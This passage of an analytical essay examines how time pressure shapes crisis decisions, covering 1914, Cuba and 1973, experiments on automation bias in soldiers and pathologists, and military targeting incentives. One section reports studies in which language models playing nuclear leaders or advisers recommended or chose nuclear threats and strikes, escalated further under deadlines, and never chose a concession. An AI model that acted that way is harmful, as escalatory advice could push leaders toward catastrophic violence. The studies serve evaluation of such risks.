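Kennedy could take several days only because the Soviets did not know he had found their missiles. Taylor warned that if they learned of a coming strike, they could hide the mobile missiles under trees almost at once. McNamara feared that they would instead prepare the missiles for launch.

The White House therefore restricted the photographs to a small group, and Bundy suggested calling the meetings "intensive budget review sessions". *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) describes how Kennedy kept to his public schedule, including a campaign trip to Connecticut on 17 October. McNamara had guessed that the secret would last a week. By 20 October the press was close to the story. Kennedy announced the blockade on television on the evening of 22 October, six and a half days after Bundy had told him about the photographs.

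Secrecy had drawbacks, because allied governments could not object or suggest alternatives and nobody could ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, what he wanted. Austria-Hungary had also used secrecy to gain time in July 1914, but its leaders used that time to prepare an ultimatum they expected Serbia to reject.

### Incidents at sea and in the air

Once the blockade began, crews far from Washington and Moscow had to make decisions that could not wait days. Three of the most dangerous incidents happened on 27 October.

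Soviet officers in Cuba saw a U-2 that would soon leave Cuban airspace. When they could not reach their commander, they shot it down without approval from Moscow, killing the pilot. In the Far East, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it.

In the Atlantic, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had no contact with Moscow. According to one officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, before Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him. This account appeared decades later, and other Soviet submariners dispute parts of it.

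The president's days of deliberation gave these crews no extra time but did affect what happened next. Kennedy's advisers had planned to bomb any missile site that shot down an American plane. *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) records them discussing retaliation for the U-2 shot down over Cuba, and Kennedy putting it off. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

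### Israel in October 1973

Leaders can also wait too long. Israel relied on a small regular army to hold its borders until reservists arrived. A full call-up took about 48 hours, and military intelligence had promised at least that much warning.

Israel had plenty of warning in the autumn of 1973. Egypt and Syria massed troops near the front lines. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria was ready for war. In early October the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of both countries. But Eli Zeira, Israel's head of military intelligence, believed that Egypt would not attack until it had better long-range aircraft and missiles, and that Syria would not attack alone. He explained the troop movements as an exercise and a defensive precaution. An alarm that spring had led to expensive preparations and no war, which seemed to prove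 him right.

Early on 6 October a well-placed Egyptian source warned that the attack would come at sunset that day, but it began at about 2 p.m. Israel needed 48 hours' warning and had about ten. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

That morning Meir approved a large call-up but rejected the chief of staff's proposal to strike first. She expected to need American help and wanted no doubt about who had started the war. Her refusal is easier to defend than the failure in the preceding days to believe an attack was coming, because the United States later resupplied Israel by air. An earlier call-up would have been costly but reversible. But calling up reservists early is not safe in every crisis, since in 1914 it turned a regional war into a European one.

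Zeira's confidence did more harm than any shortage of time. As long as he and his staff could fit each new sign into their theory, another week of signs would probably not have changed their minds.

### The limits of these comparisons

The crises of 1914 and 1962 differed in many ways besides how hastily leaders acted, so comparing them does not establish that haste led to war in 1914 or that patience preserved peace in 1962. In 1962 there were two main opponents instead of five great powers, neither wanted a war, and both had nuclear weapons. The opponents in the two crises also seem to have perceived each other differently. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found that British and German documents and newspapers from 1914 increasingly exaggerated the other side's statements about power and toned down their own side's. He found a contrasting pattern in American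 and Soviet newspapers from 1962.

The two cases are not independent. Kennedy had recently read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how the war began in 1914, and told his brother he did not want to repeat its story. Some of his caution may have come from the book rather than from having days to decide.

Writers also choose these crises because they are famous. They less often mention cases in which leaders had plenty of time and decided badly. The US government debated invading Iraq for more than a year before doing so in 2003, and its main public justification, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, was wrong. Historians may also have written little about hurried decisions that turned out well.

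A single crisis can support opposite lessons. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, quote the historian Paul Kennedy's warning that 1914 offers enough data "to suit any a priori hypothesis". Holsti extended his study of 1914 to the Cuban crisis in *Crisis, escalation, war* (1972), but two crises are still very few. He had noted in 1965 that if the pattern of 1914 appeared in only one crisis in ten, a social scientist might reject his hypotheses, but a government with nuclear weapons would still have reason to worry.

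No two crises differ only in the time available to decide. The closest comparison is within the Cuban crisis, when largely the same group of Kennedy's advisers considered the same threat on 16 and 20 October and reached different conclusions. But in those four days they also received new photographs, heard from more people and watched the missiles become operational, so nobody can tell how much the extra time alone changed their conclusions.

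## Experiments on machine advice and time pressure

Experimenters can give people the same problem and change only the time they have to solve it, which historians of 1914 or 1962 cannot do. They can also plant bad advice and count how often people follow it. But the experiments are less realistic than historical cases. Most participants are students or members of the public, no lives are at stake, and the decisions often take seconds, whereas a targeting staff or a president might have minutes or days.

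### Deciding on less evidence

People who must answer sooner make more mistakes, because they have gathered less evidence by the time they answer. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and a simple model shows its shape. Suppose someone has to decide whether an aircraft is friendly. Each glance gives the right impression 70% of the time, and the person goes with the majority of their glances:

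| Glances | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 9 | 90% |

If each glance takes a second, losing four seconds lowers accuracy more when time is already short: cutting the time from nine seconds to five lowers it by about 6 percentage points, and cutting it from five to one lowers it by about 14. The model assumes that every glance provides new evidence, but if a cloud hides the tail, more glances don't improve accuracy.

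Advice from a machine is also evidence. Suppose the software is right 85% of the time and it disagrees with the person. If the person has had only one glance, there is a 71% chance that the software is right, so they should change their answer. If they have had three glances and all three agreed, that chance falls to 31%, so they should keep their answer. People in a hurry therefore have good reason to rely more on a machine, and researchers can't distinguish sensible reliance from automation bias just by counting how often people take its advice.

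### Aircraft identification at West Point

The experiment by Kahn and colleagues comes closest to the military case. In May 2025 they tested cadets training to be army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. Of the 529 cadets they invited from a compulsory course, 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had all attended university and were 25 or younger.

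Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit, then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more, with parts of the picture obscured. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters varied at random whether the advice was right, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

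The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as prone to algorithm aversion.

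The first finding is the stronger one. The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, good or bad. For rounds with wrong advice only, the rates estimated by the study's statistical model are 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the public. This is encouraging, because officers ought to care how well a system has been tested.

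But the groups differed in more than military training. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public had also answered in 2022, when people had less exposure to AI tools.

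The figures for algorithm aversion look doubtful. The study counts 516 rounds with AI advice, close to the 524 or so expected from 236 cadets completing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions. If the advice was right in half of those rounds, cadets are recorded as rejecting correct advice 229 times out of about 258, or nearly nine times in ten. Cadets who scored 77% in practice are very unlikely to have needed correcting that often. The count probably includes many rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice and the cadet kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The measure is therefore weak evidence that future officers distrust machines.

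The study also cannot show what difference three seconds made, because the experimenters changed how much of the aircraft was visible along with the time limits. Nor could it measure how often people fail to act because the software raised no alarm, since participants had no second chance to answer in the rounds without advice. Such a failure would be a serious mistake in missile warning.

The public sample of 9,000 adults came from an earlier experiment with the same task, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they understand. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets in 2025.

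### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

The best evidence on the effect of the deadline itself comes from medicine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with estimates from a real AI program, which made substantial errors on about half of them. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

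| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right judgements given up for wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The third row is the study's measure of automation bias. A certain DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert working alone gave an estimate on the correct side of that threshold, then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In the last row, 0 means the expert ignored the AI, 1 means the expert adopted its figure, and 0.5 means the expert settled halfway between the two estimates.

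The first row shows the speed-accuracy trade-off in experienced professionals. The second supports the case for machine help, because hurried experts with AI were more accurate on average than unhurried experts without it. But the AI's advice led experts across the 25% line in the wrong direction 38 times and in the right direction 29 times. Their average error could still fall because many estimates improved without crossing the line.

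The countdown did not make automation bias more frequent, but the resulting mistakes were larger. Rosbach and colleagues link this to the greater weight that hurried experts gave the AI. As the model of the glances shows, it is reasonable for people who have had less time to look to give the AI some extra weight, but the experts also leaned towards the AI when it was wrong.

Nineteen cases per condition is very few. As a rough guide, an experiment would need about 1,350 independent estimates per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 10%. This one had 280, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of time pressure on the frequency of automation bias. The difference in severity rests on the same 38 cases, and Rosbach and colleagues report it without a significance test. They also point out that pathologists are usually short of time because many cases are waiting,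 which may feel different from watching a clock run down. Officers reviewing a long target list are also under pressure from a backlog.

Earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people depend more on automation. In their review of the field, Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which people depended on it more, and a 2022 experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less. Both results are plausible. A person with no time to look may accept whatever the machine suggests, but reading and weighing a suggestion also takes time, so another person may ignore it and go with a first impression. The outcome could depend on how quickly the user can take in the advice.

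### Advice that people cannot check

The West Point cadets had a guide to compare with the picture. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used two simulated drone campaigns and found that people can be much easier to sway when they have nothing to check the advice against.

Before the task, the experimenters reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

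| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants had no way of knowing that its advice was worthless. They received no feedback on their answers and rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55%, and they switched more readily when they were less confident. Given what they believed, switching was more reasonable than the results suggest. A humanlike appearance mattered little. In the online experiment, people reversed 65% of their identifications even when the robot gave its verdict in a plain text box.

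Participants did not have to decide quickly, and time pressure would probably have made little difference, because the image held no further clues to study. A commander with plenty of time can be in a similar position if the file on a building contains only the software's conclusion. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures and recommend repeating the work with trained personnel.

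In a comparable experiment with police officers, the advice came from a person. Taylor's *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019) put 306 active officers in a firearms simulator and randomly assigned them to different radio messages. According to Forensic Magazine's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*, all the officers heard about a possible trespasser, but three groups received different versions of the call. They then watched a video and could fire laser guns at a man who might have been armed. The officers relied heavily on what the dispatcher had told them, and the experiment linked wrong information to more shootings.

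Taylor's experiment is good evidence that armed professionals let an earlier message shape what they see, as the sailors on the Vincennes did with the F-14 label. It doesn't show whether a machine's message would influence them more or less than a dispatcher's, and Taylor varied the message but not the time available.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from a robot with advice from a person. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. Each cadet then faced a hypothetical wartime choice with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About 48% of the cadets changed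 their answer, and the share was nearly the same in both groups.

The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had moved changed their answer again. It is worrying that people who will command troops changed their judgements so easily, but the cadets had nothing to lose by changing a hypothetical answer, and no group answered three times without advice. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between robot and human. The study did not vary the deadline, so it cannot show whether hurried cadets would change their answers even more easily.

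### When people reject the machine

By contrast, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The study, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a realistic replica of a decision-support system for targeting. When the system explained its recommendations, participants were less averse and evaluated them more thoughtfully. These findings come from the study's abstract, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

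Caution about a strike that could kill many civilians isn't necessarily a bias, though. Suppose an officer thinks hitting the wrong building is nine times as bad as hitting the right one is good. The officer should approve a strike only if the chance of being right is above 90%. It would therefore be correct to reject a recommendation from software that is right 85% of the time, even though the software may well be more reliable than the officer. Algorithm aversion is easier to establish in a task like identifying aircraft, where both kinds of mistake can carry the same penalty.

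A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A tool that is right 97% of the time, like the best one in the Air Force's DASH-3 trial, could therefore make fewer errors while its users miss a larger share of them.

### Language models in simulated crises

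Commanders and political leaders could also ask a large language model what to do in a crisis. It would answer within seconds or minutes, leaving more time to discuss the answer. The danger is that the advice favours force, particularly if they tell the model that time is running out.

Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2024. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they had five models play military and foreign-policy decision-makers, and all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues found much the same in 12 newer models in 2025.

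Payne (2026) added deadlines in *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. Nine games had no explicit deadline, and the other twelve had a time limit that the models knew about.

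GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak score was 175 without a deadline, which corresponds to nuclear posturing, and 900 with one, which is beyond a threat of strategic nuclear strikes. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 was already near the top of the scale in open-ended games, and peaked at around 850 with or without a deadline.

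These deadlines fixed the turn on which the game would end. They did not shorten the time for thinking, since the models went through the same steps of reflection, forecasting and decision as before. On a known last turn, a losing side gains nothing by waiting, and its opponent has no later turn in which to respond. Human players might gamble in the same situation. The result is much more relevant to leaders who believe that their last chance to act is about to pass, as German leaders did in 1914, than to officers who have too little time to check a report.

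Payne also built the deadlines into particular stories, including one in which a government was fighting for its survival, so the stories may explain part of the change. He acknowledges this, but thinks each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline mattered. GPT-5.2 played only twelve games against the other two models, four open-ended and eight with a deadline. The simulation also imitated accidents by randomly replacing some moves with more violent ones, and both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it was because of such an accident.

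Regardless of deadlines, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Khrushchev's removal of the missiles from Cuba would have been such a move. If models also leave out concessions when they advise people, a leader in a hurry might see a list of options that doesn't include the way out.

But Payne's models played leaders, while an adviser's recommendation goes to a person who can refuse it. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing advice. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios, and put every version of each question to each model five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Most of these recommended threats.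 Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

Jensen and colleagues then added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often as a result. The experiment did not test deadlines, and it can't show which sentence mattered because both appeared together.

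The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, although some of the disagreement may have come from shuffling the order of the options. A staff that asks once may mistake a chance result for a consistent recommendation. Asking five times would take little time, and if the answers differed, the staff would at least know not to treat any one of them as the model's consistent recommendation.

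Whether a deadline by itself makes a model's advice more escalatory remains open, because none of these studies has varied the deadline alone. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models received an identical history of a crisis between two invented countries and each made a single decision in the tenth round. Only the language of the prompt varied. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. It would not be hard to test deadlines the same way, by keeping the language fixed and varying one sentence about how long the leader has to decide.

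Human players would make a useful comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave models the same briefings and options that people had received in crisis exercises. If people and models both escalated as a deadline approached, the cause would more likely be the situation than the software.

### What nobody has tested on serving commanders

These experiments show that wrong advice from a machine leads some people, including experienced professionals, to give up right answers. The rate varies widely. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, they gave up about one in ten of the right answers that the AI contradicted. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people reversed about six in ten of their answers, right or wrong, when the robot disagreed. The tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one cause, but whether people could check the advice is an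 obvious candidate.

The effect of a deadline is much less certain. Of the experiments above, only Rosbach and colleagues' varied the time limit separately, and their participants were pathologists. Kahn and colleagues tested future officers who had never commanded in combat. They recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid-career and senior officers, who may be more or less prone to bias. Other researchers have surveyed members of the US armed forces about AI, but people's answers about trusting a machine may not match what they do when its advice conflicts with their own judgment.

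The experiments' deadlines of seven or ten seconds are about what the Iranian general said the operator in Tehran had. They are far shorter than the minutes available for a missile warning, or the hours a staff may have for a fixed target such as a building. The results may not carry over to these longer decisions, because people with an hour can order a new photograph or telephone someone instead of only looking again at what is in front of them.

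Real decisions also involve several people. A commander sees a recommendation that an analyst has already accepted, and each may assume that the other has checked it. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to study a related problem, in which staff must follow standing procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants.

An experiment that answered the main question would give serving officers a realistic queue of targets and software recommendations, some of which the experimenters know to be wrong. It would vary the number of cases per hour separately from the time allowed for each. The experimenters would record which errors the officers caught, which correct recommendations they rejected, and whether they used any extra time to look for new evidence.

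## Why institutions act on what the system says

People in an experiment seldom face consequences for a wrong answer, but an officer can lose a career over one. The officer's institution also decides what earns a promotion, which programmes get funded and who may object. These incentives can lead people to act on a warning or a target nomination that they privately doubt.

### The price of each mistake

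Consider an official who thinks a warning has a probability p of being right. If the official acts and the warning is false, they pay a personal cost, C_false, such as a reprimand. If they ignore it and it is true, they pay C_miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of ignoring the warning is p × C_miss. Acting is therefore the safer choice for the official if:

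**p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)**

If ignoring a true warning is nine times as bad as acting on a false one, the official acts once the probability that the warning is true reaches 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%.

The best threshold for the country may differ from the official's. Suppose acting on a false warning and ignoring a true one would harm the country equally, so that acting makes sense only above 50%. When the warning has a 10% to 50% chance of being right, acting is then better for the official but worse for the country. This can happen even if the official understands the software perfectly and has plenty of time. In the forecasting example, an alarm in a tense week meant a 9% chance of attack. An official with a blame ratio of 11 to 1 would act on that alarm, although about ten in eleven such alarms would be false.

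The US Navy's treatment of two crews in the Persian Gulf suggests how unequal the consequences of firing and not firing can be. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship had not fired a shot. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, the admiral who investigated found that the ship's weapons could have dealt with the threat "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit". A Navy review recommended courts-martial for the captain and the weapons officer, but the fleet commander reprimanded them instead, and both left the Navy. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the captain lost about $100,000 in expected retirement pay and the weapons officer gave up any right to a pension.

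The next year the crew of the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators recommended no disciplinary action. The defence secretary withdrew a letter of censure proposed for an officer who had not adequately checked what he told the captain. Admiral Crowe said the captain "did what his nation expected of him" (Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*).

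A captain who compared the outcomes for the Stark and the Vincennes could reasonably conclude that holding fire was worse for a career than firing, but two cases are too few to show how the penalties generally compare. The cases also differed in other ways, since the charges against the Stark's officers concerned the ship's general readiness and the Vincennes was in a gunfight. A captain who waits too long may also die, and changing the disciplinary rules cannot remove that risk.

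Institutions can also go from being blamed for missed attacks to being blamed for false alarms. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes this as "accountability ping-pong" in the United States. Critics blamed the intelligence agencies for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. An agency criticized for missing an attack lowers its threshold for issuing warnings, which produces false alarms. When critics complain about those, it raises the threshold again. Israel's costly false alarm in the spring of 1973 may have raised its threshold for warnings that October.

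Tetlock and Mellers point out that moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, an agency has to get better at telling real threats from false ones. But blame gives it little reason to try, because people tend to judge a decision by its outcome rather than by how carefully it was made.

### Sharing the blame with software

Software can change the personal consequences of a decision. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who wrongly overrides a recommendation will take the blame, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the AI.

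Suppose an official would be blamed nine times as much for missing an attack (C_miss = 9) as for acting on a false alarm (C_false = 1), and that agreeing with the software halves the blame for a mistake. If the software raises an alarm, C_false falls to 0.5, and the official acts when about 5% sure of an attack instead of 10%. If the software reports nothing, the official can share the blame for not acting, so C_miss falls to 4.5 and the official needs to be about 18% sure before acting. The same official would therefore need to be more than three times as sure to act without the software's support.

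In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this problem mathematically. In their model, a recommendation informs people but also becomes the default, and departing from it carries a penalty. A judge, for instance, may hesitate to release a defendant whom an algorithm has rated as high-risk. People then follow the recommendation more than the information in it justifies. McLaughlin and Spiess show that decisions can sometimes improve when the algorithm withholds its recommendation.

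A superior may directly penalize someone for departing from the default. theHRDirector's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes a laboratory experiment in which managers paid smaller bonuses to people who overrode an AI recommendation, even when the override led to a better result. The experiment did not involve soldiers, but a junior analyst could face the same problem with a commander who trusts the software.

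### Counting targets

Superiors who measure staff by the number of targets they produce reward those who check least. Suppose two reviewers each work a 12-hour shift on proposed targets, 10% of which are wrong. One spends 15 minutes on each, finds every error, and approves 43 of 48. The other spends five minutes on each, finds no errors, and approves all 144, including about 14 that are wrong. Measured by the number of targets approved, the second reviewer is more than three times as productive.

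The evidence that this happened in Gaza comes from the +972 Magazine source who said that superiors judged staff this way, and who compared the work to a factory. One anonymous account cannot show how widespread the practice was or whether anyone's promotion depended on it, but the incentive has a precedent in the KGB, which praised its stations for sending alarming reports.

American commanders in Vietnam could not judge their progress by the movement of a front line, so they relied heavily on counts of enemy dead. Officers under pressure to show progress inflated the numbers, and some units counted dead civilians as enemy fighters. A count of proposed targets is even easier to raise, because it does not depend on finding bodies.

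Officials also use such counts to show that software works. According to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, stated in a sworn declaration that AI had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. These figures measure output, and judging the quality of the targeting would also require knowing how many of the targets were what the planners thought they were.

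The law of war does little to limit how many targets a force attacks if each one is lawful. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that the law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Armed forces have always left many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or political reasons and sometimes because they could not find or reach them all. Software that finds many more targets weakens the practical limit, so a force can cause far more destruction without breaking the law.

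Shereshevsky, a legal scholar, offers this as a theoretical argument. He leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software or would attack as many targets as their staff could find.

### The Pentagon's race

Pete Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, in a memo he signed on 9 January. He describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which in AI usually means that a system does what its developers and users intend.

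Most of the memo is about how fast the department adopts AI, which need not change how long an officer takes to decide on a strike. But Hegseth also orders monthly reports on "operational cycle-time" for seven leading projects, one of which develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". These reports go to the deputy secretary, so project leaders have a reason to shorten the cycle, which includes human review.

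The strategy could also leave users knowing less about the software's mistakes. Hegseth wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and his under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, told GovCIO Media that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", and Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as calling such barriers "operational risks". A new board can waive any testing requirement that isn't in a statute.

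Thirty days may be enough for useful testing. To be 95% confident that a model is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases, testers need about 300 cases without an error, or ten a day. For an error rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000, or 100 a day. They could manage this if they already had realistic cases with known answers and the model made no errors. Rare errors, and errors that appear only when an enemy is trying to deceive the system, would take much longer to find.

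Hegseth's impatience is partly justified, because slow modernisation also harms people, as the outdated target database behind the Minab strike showed. A department that took that lesson seriously would quickly replace the database without treating testing as an obstacle.

### Budgets and past spending

Under the strategy, Hegseth also tied future funding for AI systems principally to measures of how much people use them and how they affect missions. The department's cost-assessment director will review exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI" and may change their funding. Commanders therefore have a reason to include AI in exercises even if it adds nothing, and programme managers have a reason to encourage its use.

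Whether a unit looks successful depends on how officials define the effect on missions. A unit that rejects bad recommendations may look like a failure if officials count only log-ins and completed strikes, but it would look good if they also counted the errors that reviewers catch.

Money already spent is another incentive to use a system, even though using it can't recover the money. An official who championed an expensive purchase may look foolish if the staff ignore it, and could press them to use it. The evidence for this incentive is weaker than for the others. Heavy use of a costly system isn't good evidence by itself, since a force that already owns the software pays little for each further use and may find it helpful. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command until 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often had to leave information "on the floor" because they had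 too few analysts. A commander short of analysts has a good reason to want the software, regardless of what it cost.

### The fear of a faster opponent

Even a commander who would prefer to go slowly may worry that the enemy won't. The table gives one side's result, with higher numbers better. The opponent faces the same choice:

| | Opponent is careful | Opponent is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **We are careful** | 3 | 1 |
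| **We are fast** | 4 | 2 |

Each side gains a point by hurrying, whatever the opponent does. Both therefore hurry and get 2 points each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had been careful.

This reasoning fits two artillery batteries trying to find and hit each other, but not an attack on a building, where the attacker can usually spend another hour checking the address without losing anything, however fast the enemy's staff works. A policy of speed for all decisions therefore applies the reasoning to many cases it doesn't fit.

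American officers often describe their rivals as less scrupulous about automation. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, and gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. Such weapons may well exist, but they are poor evidence that Chinese or Russian staffs review targets faster than American ones.

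The fear that an enemy will decide faster may influence policy more than it influences individual officers. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about military AI and varied whether the other countries using the same technology were allies, partners or adversaries. The officers' trust was about the same in each case. Some felt less confident if an adversary had the technology, and one reasoned that China might have developed countermeasures. However, Lushenko did not tell any of the officers that the enemy would decide faster, so the survey did not test this fear directly.

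### Fewer people to object

If a specialist objects in writing that a building looks like a school, a commander who attacks it cannot later claim that nobody knew. The objection therefore raises C_false for the commander, and removing the specialist lowers it.

The Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm in 2022, after a missile strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives. Around 200 people worked on it. Their job was to map where civilians lived and moved, keep the no-strike lists up to date and find out what went wrong when a strike went badly. In March 2026, ProPublica reported that about 90% of this effort was gone. Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one, then refilled "a handful" of the posts for the war with Iran. Hegseth had also fired the top military lawyers a month after taking office, and has described such lawyers as "roadblocks".

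US forces hit roughly 460 targets a day early in the Iran campaign. At that rate, ten specialists working 12-hour days could have spent almost 16 minutes on each target, while one specialist would have had about a minute and a half. In practice, such a team would concentrate on targets near civilians, but one person could do little of that work either.

Critics of the programme argued that the law of war and normal targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly. The blame formula gives this argument some support. A specialist will be in serious trouble for clearing a target that turns out to be a school, but may never hear again about an objection to a genuine missile store, and so might object too often. But many senior officers seem to have found the advice useful. General Dan Caine, the chairman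 of the Joint Chiefs, wrote during his confirmation that commanders "see positive impacts from the program".

In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general described the civilian-protection efforts as largely "inactive", according to a later ProPublica article. Current and former staff told ProPublica it was impossible to know whether a larger team would have prevented deaths in Yemen or Iran. The cuts were a political choice, not a result of software, but they came as software was increasing the number of targets that somebody needed to question.

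British targeting staff also include a policy adviser who can object to a strike. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and the policy adviser then considers whether to carry it out. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn local people against the forces that need their help. These effects may appear months after the strike has been counted as a success.

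### Why officers hold back

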